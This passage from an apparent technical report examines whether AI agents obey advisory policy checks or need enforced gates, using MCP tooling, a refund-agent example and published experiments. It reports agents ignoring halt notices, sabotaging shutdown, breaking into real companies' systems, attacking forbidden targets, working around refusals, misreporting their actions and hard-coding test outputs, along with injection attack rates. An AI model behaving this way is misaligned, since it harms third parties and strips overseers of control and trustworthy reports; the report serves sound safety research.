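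The second package, `mcp-trust-proxy`, is harder to classify. Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* describes it as sitting in front of any MCP server, but in the sample code the developer's program calls `authorize()`, reads the verdict and then forwards the tool call itself. A program that skipped `authorize()` would still reach the server. The package is therefore a decision point, and it becomes part of a binding check only if the developer also builds a way to enforce its verdicts.

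The caller also supplies the facts on which `authorize()` bases its verdict: the agent's identifier, its trust score (from 0 to 1,000), its capabilities and the name of the tool. These don't include the call's arguments, so a $20 refund and a $620 refund get the same verdict. If the calling code passes an out-of-date trust score, the verdict is based on that score. The result includes the time of the check and the score "at decision time", which a program could use to reject old verdicts, but the sample checks only whether the verdict is positive.

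Another component in the guide, `MCPGateway`, does receive the arguments. Microsoft describes it as failing closed, because it denies the call if an unexpected error occurs during evaluation. In the sample program, though, the gateway again returns the denial as a value to the developer's code, which has to stop the call.

The third package, `mcp-trust-server`, offers six tools that an agent may call, including `check_trust`. In an example on the package page from AgentMesh, the toolkit's component for identity and trust, a user asks Claude whether an agent is trusted, and Claude calls `check_trust` with that agent's identifier. The tool returns "true", with a score of 500 against a minimum of 500. Microsoft gives new agents a score of 500, and the default minimum is also 500, so an agent with no history passes.

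In the shop, the support agent could call `check_trust` before it hands a refund to a helper agent. If the tool returned "false", the support agent could still hand the refund over. The tool also takes only the helper's identifier as an argument, so it could not apply the $500 rule.

Another of the six tools, `record_interaction`, raises an agent's score after a reported success and lowers it after a reported failure. The caller supplies the outcome as an argument. If the support agent does not report that a helper paid the wrong customer, the helper's score does not fall, and the next `check_trust` returns the same result as before. The check therefore relies on callers to report outcomes as well as to follow its verdicts.

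The toolkit can also run as a sidecar, a separate program that runs next to the agent and answers requests over a web interface. Microsoft's *Integration Tiers* states that the sidecar does not intercept tool calls. The software that coordinates the agent has to call it, and an agent that bypasses this software also bypasses the policy. Microsoft calls this a deliberate design choice.

### Decision services

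Some companies sell policy decisions as a service and leave enforcement to the customer. Help Net Security's *Obsidian expands AI agent security with runtime policy enforcement*, based on an announcement by Obsidian Security, describes one such product. The customer's gateway, harness or workflow sends each action to Obsidian's engine through the Policy Decision API and enforces the decision it receives.

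The service can use facts that the gateway lacks. A gateway in the shop can read the amount and the customer number in a refund request, but Obsidian's engine can also check identity and employment records. It could then refuse the refund because the employee who started the agent left the company yesterday. The shop also avoids keeping a copy of each policy in every gateway, where the copies could become inconsistent.

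The verdict still has no effect until the customer's gateway applies it. If the shop connects its main gateway to the service but forgets the one its returns department uses, refunds through the second gateway go unchecked. The shop also has to decide what a gateway does when the service doesn't respond. The available verdicts depend on the gateway too, because Obsidian offers human approval only "where supported".

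Obsidian also sells a proxy that checks each MCP call before it reaches the business application. Customers can therefore get verdicts from the same engine through the proxy, which sits in the call's path, or through a component that has to request them.

Dynamo AI's *Runtime Integrations* describes this choice for AgentWarden, a comparable product. Customers who own the program that runs their agent add checkpoints to it before prompts, before tool calls and after tool outputs. Customers who use Claude Code, Codex or Cursor install hooks, and those with a gateway send events from it. Dynamo AI advises them to find the place where AgentWarden can "observe the action boundary and enforce the decision". Buyers of any decision service have to find that place in their own systems, because the vendor's policy engine does not create one.

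### What MCP leaves to the host application

MCP does not specify who checks a tool call. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that the protocol has "no built-in point where policy is evaluated before a call is executed". The protocol defines how a client lists a tool server's tools and calls them. The client is the part of the host that talks to the server, and the host is the application that contains the language model, such as the shop's harness.

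Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July 2026 revision of the specification, calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. A policy tool such as `check_refund` is available to the model in the same way as the refund tool, so the model may call either one first.

Under the specification, servers "MUST" validate inputs, implement proper access controls and limit the rate of calls. Clients "SHOULD" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user the inputs before calling the server. There "SHOULD" also always be a person who can refuse a tool call. In such specifications, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason, so a harness that pays refunds overnight without asking anyone to confirm them can still conform.

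The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the document gives the word its formal meaning only in capitals. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that implementers should build consent and access controls into their applications. According to Microsoft, most MCP code libraries leave these controls to the host application by default. Developers who build a harness on such a library have to write the approval prompt themselves.

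#### Tools that describe their own behaviour

A check may also depend on the tool's cooperation. MCP lets a server annotate its tools with short statements about what each one does. The `readOnlyHint` annotation marks a tool that does not modify its environment, and `destructiveHint` marks one whose changes may be destructive. A client can use these annotations to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation.

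If the payments server wrongly marked its refund function as read-only, a client that relied on the annotation could issue refunds without asking for confirmation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable", according to a March post by the protocol's maintainers (2026). The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

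A policy engine can usefully draw on annotations from a company's own servers. A tool with no annotations counts by default as one that may make destructive changes, so a missing annotation should lead to more caution. However, the maintainers report that many servers omit annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. They write that annotations in general "aren't enforcement" and recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

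### Why operators use advisory checks

An advisory check may be the only kind an operator can add. Suppose the shop rents its support agent from another company and uses a payment provider's tool server. The shop can't change the harness or the server, but the rental company lets it add tools and instructions, so it can offer `check_refund` and hope the agent uses it. The *Agent Integration Boundary Guide* for Gait, a policy tool for agents, gives similar advice for agents whose tool calls an operator cannot intercept. In that case, Gait can still observe and report calls, but it cannot block them.

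Advisory checks also give a well-meaning agent information it lacks. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) argues that ordinary access control cannot convey what an operator wants. A server admits an agent with valid credentials and rejects one without them, but it has no way to tell an admitted agent that this is a production system where automated work is unwelcome.

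Munirathinam proposes a standard message for this purpose, the Recuse Signal. It consists of one line in a fixed format, followed by an explanation in ordinary language. The line contains one of four directives:

- `deny` asks the agent to withdraw.
- `throttle` asks it to proceed slowly.
- `warn` gives advice.
- `halt` asks an agent that is already working to stop.

The line can also include a reason, a contact and an expiry date. An agent that follows the standard treats a directive it does not recognise as `deny`.

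The message travels over channels the server already has. When an agent logs in to a machine remotely, the message appears in the login banner, and the accompanying script always reports success so that it cannot block the login. For PostgreSQL, a database system, Munirathinam built a proxy that adds the message as a notice and passes everything else on unchanged. An agent that connects directly to the database instead of through the proxy gets no notice.

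The version for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, has two modes. When an agent tries to create a program, one mode allows it and sends the agent the message as a warning. The other refuses and returns the same message as the explanation. The operator can switch between advice and a block without changing the wording. Neither mode covers an agent that only reads data, because the part of Kubernetes that runs the check does not receive read requests.

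The message has to reach the model to have any effect. A login banner may not appear when an agent's software sends a single command without opening an interactive session. The agent then proceeds without seeing the banner, even if it would have complied.

#### The precedent of robots.txt

Munirathinam compares the signal to robots.txt, a convention dating from the 1990s and standardized in 2022 as RFC 9309. A site's owner publishes a text file that lists the pages automatic crawlers should leave alone. A search engine's crawler is supposed to fetch the file first and skip those pages. If it requests one anyway, robots.txt doesn't stop the server from delivering it.

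The comparison to robots.txt is accurate about enforcement, since Munirathinam states that the Recuse Signal is not a security boundary and that a client with valid credentials can ignore it. It is less accurate about how the caller responds. A crawler follows robots.txt because a developer wrote code to read the file, so it behaves the same way on every site. An agent that finds a Recuse notice usually has no such code, so the model has to decide what to do. Because the notice has a fixed format, developers could make their harnesses search for it, which would make an agent's response as consistent as a crawler's.

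### What the record leaves out

A policy service can log every question and answer. If its log shows that it refused a $620 refund at 14:02, and the payment provider's records show a $620 refund to the same customer at 14:03, the shop knows that the agent received the refusal and issued the refund anyway. Without the log, the shop couldn't tell whether the agent had ignored a refusal or forgotten to ask.

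But the log contains only the refunds that somebody asked about. In an invented week, the service receives 40 questions about refunds above $500. The agent pays the 34 refunds that the service allows and none of the six it refuses. Compliance looks perfect from the log and those six customers' accounts. The payment provider's records, however, contain 46 refunds above $500. Nobody asked about the other 12, about a quarter of the total.

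The shop can find these 12 only by comparing the log with a record that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The comparison also reveals mismatches like the laptop and its warranty, which appear as two unmatched entries, a $480 question and a $620 payment. The shop needs a reliable way to pair entries, such as an order number in both records, because a customer may receive two refunds of the same size.

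An entry marked "allowed" is also weak evidence that the action succeeded. In its April post, Microsoft wrote that the toolkit's logs record execution outcomes. However, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that the logs record what an agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but do not verify the result in the outside world. A refund that the payment provider accepted and later reversed could therefore remain in the log as allowed.

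An "allowed" answer also doesn't prove that a rule was in force. Microsoft warns that if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action by default, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". The shop can test for this by asking the service about a $620 refund that has no approval and checking that the answer is a refusal.

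## Do agents obey a check they could ignore?

The `check_refund` tool protects the shop only when the model calls it and follows the answer. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of how often current models call a policy tool before acting when they could skip it. The closest direct evidence comes from Munirathinam's experiments with the Recuse Signal, the notice used to ask an agent with valid credentials to withdraw, slow down, heed a warning or stop. Four models complied in 66 of 80 trials when they received a notice to leave at login, but most models carried on when the notice arrived in the middle of a task.

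### Asking an agent to leave

In the first experiment, each agent had working credentials for a remote server and the harmless task of reporting its free disk space. The login notice prohibited automated access and asked any AI agent to disconnect and tell its operator. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each withdrew in all five trials, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its trials. When Munirathinam suppressed the notice, the two OpenAI models completed the task every time, so the notice was the reason they withdrew.

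Munirathinam then added a line to the agents' instructions saying that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o now went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. One Claude Code agent explained that the server was "the authoritative source at the point of access". GPT-4o may well have been right to go ahead, since an owner can make exceptions and operators normally control an agent's instructions. But a model that trusts a line in a support ticket just as much could easily be persuaded to ignore a refusal.

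A larger experiment gave five models 20 attempts each:

| Model | Withdrew when asked to leave |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 trials in which it registered the notice |

In its other 17 trials, Llama produced garbled output and never connected, so Munirathinam leaves Llama out of the combined figure of 66 in 80, or 82.5 per cent. The rate varies by model. An operator who runs Gemini 2.5 Flash should expect something nearer 55 per cent, and one who runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 something nearer 100.

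### Warnings and requests to slow down

The experiment also tested the two milder directives, `throttle` and `warn`. Agents registered one of these notices in 176 trials and never withdrew. So they were responding to the notice's content, not just its presence.

The milder directives achieved very little, though. An agent that receives `warn` is supposed to acknowledge the notice and then proceed, but none of the 100 trials produced an acknowledgement, so no operator would have learned of the warning. In 12 of those trials Llama never registered the notice, but in the other 88 the agent could have passed it on and did not. If the shop's policy service answered "allowed, but this customer has claimed for three broken televisions", the shop could not count on the agent to tell anyone.

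Agents that received `throttle` ran about as many commands as agents that received no notice. This is weaker evidence that agents ignore `throttle` than it seems, because the task gave them little to slow down. Gemini needed only one command in 19 of 20 trials, with or without the notice.

### Noticing a request and obeying it

For the mid-task experiments, Munirathinam gave agents a longer job: a server health check that covered disk space, memory, system load and the busiest programs. After its first or second command, the agent received a `halt` notice with instructions to issue no further commands and report back. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output, where a real server could put it, or as a separate message in the conversation.

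Two measurements separate noticing from obeying. An agent "acknowledged" the halt if its final message referred to it, and "stopped" if it ran no more commands:

| Model | Where the notice appeared | Acknowledged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Separate message | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, later run | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
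| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Moving the halt notice out of the command output made the OpenAI models acknowledge it every time instead of never, but none of them stopped. They typically ran the remaining commands, wrote the summary and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini usually acknowledged the notice and stopped, but in at least three trials it acknowledged the notice and kept going.

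The acknowledgement figure may understate how often models saw the notice, because a model could register it without mentioning it in its final message. The figure for stopping is also a little harsh. As Munirathinam concedes, an agent that finishes two harmless read-only commands before reporting back is winding down as much as it is disobeying. The same habit would be more serious in the shop, where the remaining step might be the refund.

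If the model overlooks a refusal, the harness can present it more prominently, but the operator needs a different remedy if the model reads the refusal and continues anyway. The model is probably less likely to overlook a `check_refund` verdict than the halt notice, because the verdict is the response to a call the model made.

Compliance at one moment can poorly predict compliance at another. GPT-4o mini withdrew in every login trial but stopped in none of the mid-task ones. Munirathinam attributes the difference to commitment, because an agent gives up little by withdrawing at login, whereas a halt conflicts with work already under way. He compares this with a 2025 study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. In the worst case, this happened in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction to allow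 the shutdown.

### Ending the loop in software

The last experiment compared cooperation with enforcement on a simulated task. Six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each received a halt notice in 20 trials and could either stop or continue. In another 20 trials per model, the harness searched every tool result for the notice and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found one.

When agents received the notice without enforcement, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models stopped in eight of 100. Agents took 195 further actions after the unenforced notice. The interceptor stopped the agents in all 120 trials, and none took another action.

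The second result follows from the software's design. Once the software finds the notice, the model never gets another turn, so the outcome doesn't depend on its willingness to stop. The 120 trials test whether the software works with six models' ways of calling tools, including several calls at once. Munirathinam also ran 60 trials without a notice, and the interceptor ended none of them.

The interceptor works only inside the loop it wraps, and only if the notice appears in a tool result. It also cannot identify who wrote the notice, so an attacker who put the notice on a web page that the agent reads could stop the agent's work, although this would not pay out a refund.

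#### How far the results carry over

Munirathinam, the study's only author, calls the measurements pilot-scale. The samples are small, so the rates can vary considerably by chance. GPT-4o withdrew in five of five trials in the first experiment and in 15 of 20 in the larger one, and both results are compatible with the same underlying rate. All the login trials used one protocol and a short task, and most of the models were a year or more behind the best available in late 2026.

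Automated scoring added some uncertainty. An early version counted any mention of the word "recuse" as an acknowledgement. This produced a false hit in trials without any notice, because the demonstration account was named `recuse-demo` and its name appeared in ordinary lists of running programs. Munirathinam corrected the rule and checked a sample of 30 trials from the larger login experiment by hand.

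The bigger obstacle for the shop is that the notice applies to the agent's presence on a server or its whole task, while a policy verdict applies to one proposed action and usually leaves the agent free to do something else. A model might give up a refund more readily than a whole task, or it might look for another way to make the refund.

### Newer models and refused actions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test closer to the shop's situation. In Codex, a second model can review commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox and block those it judges unsafe. The agent then receives a refusal message with an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. OpenAI started each trial just after such a refusal. The agent could end the task or find a safer method, but it failed if it tried a similar command or exploited a badly configured review system.

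GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of trials at its highest reasoning setting. Nearly all of these attempts were similar commands, and in 0.3 per cent of trials the model exploited a gap in the review system. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned the test itself.

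Compliance was much lower when the obstacle came from the agent's environment, such as an "access denied" error or a notice about content policy. Sol looked for a way around these in 64 per cent of trials and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. The two tests used different situations, so the wording of the refusal cannot explain the whole gap. Still, it would be better for the shop's `check_refund` to return "do not issue this refund by any route" than a bare "false".

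Neither test measures whether a model remembers to ask in the first place. For that, the nearest evidence is OpenAI's set of office tasks with misleading details and unclear instructions. OpenAI ran them with and without a written policy telling the model when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. These are the rates of unauthorised transactions:

| Model | Without the written policy | With the written policy |
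|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The instruction prevented about four fifths of the unauthorised transactions by the three older models. It made less difference to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions. Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. Even with the instruction, every model still made some unauthorised transactions. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so a shop with ordinary customers should see fewer mistakes.

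Tests of business agents give comparable figures. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 tasks that forbid certain actions or arguments, or protect certain records. Across 16 runs of these tasks, agents broke none of the restrictions in 91.2 per cent of 2,640 trials. An agent that does nothing also breaks no restrictions, so this rate alone is a poor measure of how useful the agents were.

A test that looks only for forbidden actions may also miss the most likely failure in the shop, which is that the agent forgets to call `check_refund`. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which studies agents that have to follow a company's written rules, describes failures of this kind, in which the customer and the agent are both honest but the agent omits a step, such as verifying identity before a refund. The test would not count the missed call as a failure if the refund happened to be permissible.

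### Agents that left their stated scope

Operators also rely on cooperation when they tell an agent which systems it may access but don't block the others. In May 2026, the testing firm Irregular gave Google's Gemini a cybersecurity task against a fictional company. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, a configuration error gave Gemini internet access, and a real company had the same name as the fictional one. Over several runs, Gemini got into the systems of three real companies, once by guessing a password and twice by using publicly available login details.

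ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test. Google, which did not regard the events as misalignment, also said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real. This is Google's own account of an unnamed model that was not its latest. On that account, Gemini respected the boundary once it recognised it, but by then it had already entered the systems. A working network block would have kept it out despite the mistake.

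ETV Bharat contrasts this with a similar incident in which Anthropic's Claude realised that it had reached real companies but did not stop. The two accounts resemble Munirathinam's distinction, since both models recognised the boundary but only one turned back.

A larger incident occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test with extremely hard hacking problems and a tempting target outside the assigned system. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at its highest reasoning setting and without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of trials. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48 per cent for what appears to be the same test, possibly at other settings. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the target, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish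 that it would respect every boundary in real use.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and OpenAI shelved its planned release in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also gave less reliable accounts of its own actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue without asking permission and use outside services even when that might be unsafe. At the same time, it had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles, and for an agent a refused refund is one such obstacle.

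OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the compliance rates that developers measure overstate compliance in ordinary work. Operators should measure compliance again after each change of model, since a newer version may comply less than the one it replaces.

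### One lapse in a hundred refunds

Suppose the shop's agent calls `check_refund` and follows the verdict for 99 per cent of refunds, an invented figure that is better than most of those above. If each refund is independent of the others, the chance of no lapse in *n* refunds is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 refunds that is about 37 per cent, so the shop has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one lapse. At ten refunds an hour, the agent handles 100 refunds in ten hours.

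| Compliance per refund | No lapse in 10 refunds | No lapse in 100 | No lapse in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Not every lapse costs money, because most refunds would have passed the check anyway. If one refund in ten needs a manager's approval and lapses fall at random, the shop would make about one refund in a thousand without the approval it needed.

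Lapses probably do not fall at random. In Munirathinam's last experiment, one model stopped every time and the other five hardly ever did, so the average of 23 per cent would be a poor guide to any single agent's next 20 trials. Lapses can also cluster within one agent's work. If a faulty prompt makes an agent skip every check on one day in 100, and it complies perfectly on all other days, its average compliance is still 99 per cent. But a day with 100 refunds has a 99 per cent chance of no lapses and a 1 per cent chance of 100.

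In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran a GPT-5.4 agent on customer-service tasks with company policies and counted how often it succeeded in all four attempts at a task. Without their additional guidance, the average was 42 per cent. The single-attempt success rate this implies depends on how much the failures cluster on particular tasks. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would be about 80 per cent, because 0.805⁴ is 0.42. If the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, it would be 42 per cent. Success here includes finishing the task as well as following the policy, but the same arithmetic applies to compliance.

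Attackers also make lapses cluster, because someone who finds a message that persuades the agent to skip the check can send it again. OpenAI reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of succeeding against Astra. But these figures are averages over many scenarios, and an attacker would concentrate on those where the agent is most vulnerable.

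Small tests cannot show that an agent complies reliably enough to handle so many refunds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in all 20 login trials, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level its true rate could be as low as 83 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent complies at least 99 per cent of the time, the shop would need 299 independent trials without a lapse. Those trials would also have to vary as much as its customers do, with long conversations, angry messages and false claims of approval, because 299 runs of one polite request could all succeed for the same reason.

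## What does blocking do to the agent's work?

If the shop makes its check binding, the agent can no longer send a forbidden refund by mistake, but some of its calls will be refused. After a refusal, it may get the manager's approval and finish the job, repeat the same call, or give up on a customer who was entitled to the money. In experiments, the effect of blocking has ranged from a 12-percentage-point gain in completed tasks to the loss of most of the agent's legitimate work.

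### The same checks as advice and as gates

The most direct comparison of advice with enforcement comes from software repair. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, built an agent that fixes reported bugs and has to get past three checks:

- The agent may edit only a few suspect pieces of code, which a program picks out from the error log and the structure of the software.
- Its patch must apply cleanly and compile before any tests run.
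- The patched software must pass the tests for the reported bug before the full test suite runs.

If patches keep failing the tests for the bug, the agent has to go back and look for the fault elsewhere. In an advisory version, the agent received the results of the same checks but could carry on regardless.

Both versions attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in Python projects, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent solved 72.7 per cent of them with the checks as advice and 81.0 per cent with the checks as gates. Without any checks it solved about 68 per cent, so the information alone added roughly four percentage points and enforcement another eight. Enforcement also cut the cost per task from $0.034 to $0.01. The agent solved 42 tasks only with gates, but it solved 11 others only with advice.

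The gates probably helped by saving effort. Each run had a limit of 45 minutes and 56 tool calls. In one case without checks, the agent made 19 failed patches to the wrong file before it reached the limit. The gates sent the agent back to look for the fault again in about 15 per cent of tasks, and it went on to solve about a quarter of those.

However, these checks concern the quality of a repair, not permission to make it. A patch that does not compile cannot fix the bug, so the agent loses nothing when a gate rejects it. But an unapproved $620 refund may be what the customer needs, in which case blocking it delays or prevents a good outcome. The experiment is good evidence that agents make poor use of advice they can ignore, but it doesn't show that permission rules raise task success.

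An agent can also pass a gate without doing the job. Meng and colleagues examined 100 accepted patches by hand and found that 78 were correct. Another 12 passed every test without repairing the fault, for example by hard-coding the behaviour the tests expected. They could not determine whether the remaining 10 were correct.

### What a permission check costs

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested permission rules directly. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company under a written policy. They wrote 45 rules to cover the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. One rule requires the customer's confirmation before an exchange. The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about a program.

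Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks once under each of three conditions. The first had no guard. In the second, when the guard refused a call, it reported only that the call had not run. In the third, it also reported which rule the call had failed and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number may be higher, because Sankar and colleagues could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With the guard there were none, which follows from its design, since it runs only the calls it has allowed. The effect on task success had to be measured:

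| Model | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| **All models** | **72.7%** | **68.9%** | **70.9%** |

Refusals without explanations lowered task success by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Refusals with explanations lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Four of the five models did better with explanations, but the two-point difference between the two kinds of refusal could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that explanations raise task success.

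The largest model seems to have done worse with explanations, but they can't be the main reason. It solved 43 tasks only in the bare-refusal condition. In 35 of those, it never received a refusal in the explanation condition, so no explanation could have misled it. The simulated customers behave differently from run to run, and with one attempt per task this can easily move a single model's score by several points. This variation could also explain the 2B model's gain.

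With explained refusals, success fell by 7.9 points in the retail tasks but rose by about 2.5 points in the airline and phone tasks. One retail rule, which allows only one modification per order, was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls. This rule may account for part of the loss, but Sankar and colleagues did not test the guard without it.

### Why an explanation helps

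A bare refusal doesn't indicate whether the agent should change the amount, look something up, ask the customer or give up, so the agent may well try the same call again. The 2B model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions when refusals were bare, compared with 144 blocked calls for 104 actions when they included explanations. Across all five models, the agent's next attempt repeated the call after 30 per cent of bare refusals and 22 per cent of explained ones.

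Agents that received an explanation with the refusal also more often completed the missing step and then repeated the call successfully. They recovered 9.1 per cent of refused actions this way, compared with 5.5 per cent when agents received only a refusal. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both shares are low partly because many of the refused calls could not have been fixed. Of 1,613 refusals under the rules, 534 were for tools the agent did not have, mostly ones on the customer's own phone. In another 191, the agent had already done what it was asking to do, and in 153 the policy prohibited the action. No approval or change of amount would have helped in any of these cases, which make up more than half of the total.

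Agents solved about three quarters of the tasks in which they recovered from a refusal, and about a third of those in which they did not. The gap overstates how much recovery helps, because agents are more likely both to recover and to finish when a task is easy.

A check could also work out the correct call itself. For each of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, Sankar and colleagues had a program search for a similar call that the policy allowed. It found one for 88 of them, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 cases the fix was to send a refund to the order's original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so nobody knows yet whether agents would have accepted the corrections.

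### Rules that forbid the work itself

The same guard had a much larger effect in a second test, DTap, which mixes legitimate tasks with attacks. Here the agents could read the customer's records and public data but had no permission to change anything:

| Outcome, all models | No guard | Guard with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
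| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

A direct attack puts the malicious request in the agent's instructions, and an indirect one hides it in material the agent reads. The guard stopped most attacks of both kinds, but it also prevented three quarters of the legitimate work.

This loss of work came from the permissions, not from blocking as such. In the phone company's tasks, which rarely required changes, agents completed 75 per cent of legitimate tasks with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent with it. In the travel, finance and legal tasks, agents with the guard completed no legitimate work. The shop's refund agent would also complete none if it had permission only to read orders. The low attack figures also overstate how well the guard works, because an agent that can't change anything is of little use to an attacker either.

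Some attacks didn't need a tool call because they aimed only to make the agent write something harmful to a customer. Of these, 30.2 per cent still succeeded with the guard, compared with 41.0 per cent without it.

### When blocking raises task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that permission checks can also help an agent finish its work. The study tested GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model, on the airline tasks from τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including those the written policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the observed failures, the booking database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

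Four gates check the agent's tool calls before they run. Each gate is a short piece of code that reads the database and the proposed call, and returns a reason if it refuses the call. One checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, one checks baggage charges, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it.

| | Without gates | With gates |
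|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 5 attempts each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repeat with 15 new attempts each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| 24 tasks in which no gate did | 46.7% | 51.7% |

Blocking helps here because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. If the agent wrongly cancels a ticket, the task fails whatever it does next. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the booking stays intact and the agent can still complete the task. Consistent with this, most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something, and the small change in the others could be due to chance.

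The cancellation gate was most useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy does not allow. Agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once. The gate reads the booking itself, so the false claim does not affect the result. The shop's hook has the same advantage when it looks up approvals on file.

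#### Where the gates failed

In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal without finding a permitted alternative, and it failed all five attempts. Of the baggage gate's 42 blocks, 40 were wrong because they stopped changes that the correct solution required.

Gates also added nothing where the tools already enforced the rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools reject many forbidden changes and return an error. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 of 64 with a set of retail gates, a difference that could be due to chance. One gate had a bug that made it reject corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, which tests function calls without a written policy, a gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

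Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked. Their test of removing one gate at a time supports this less strongly than they suggest. Removing the cancellation gate from a set of five lowered success by only two points, while removing any other gate raised it by three to six points, even the passenger gate, which was also right every time it blocked. Differences of this size may be mostly noise.

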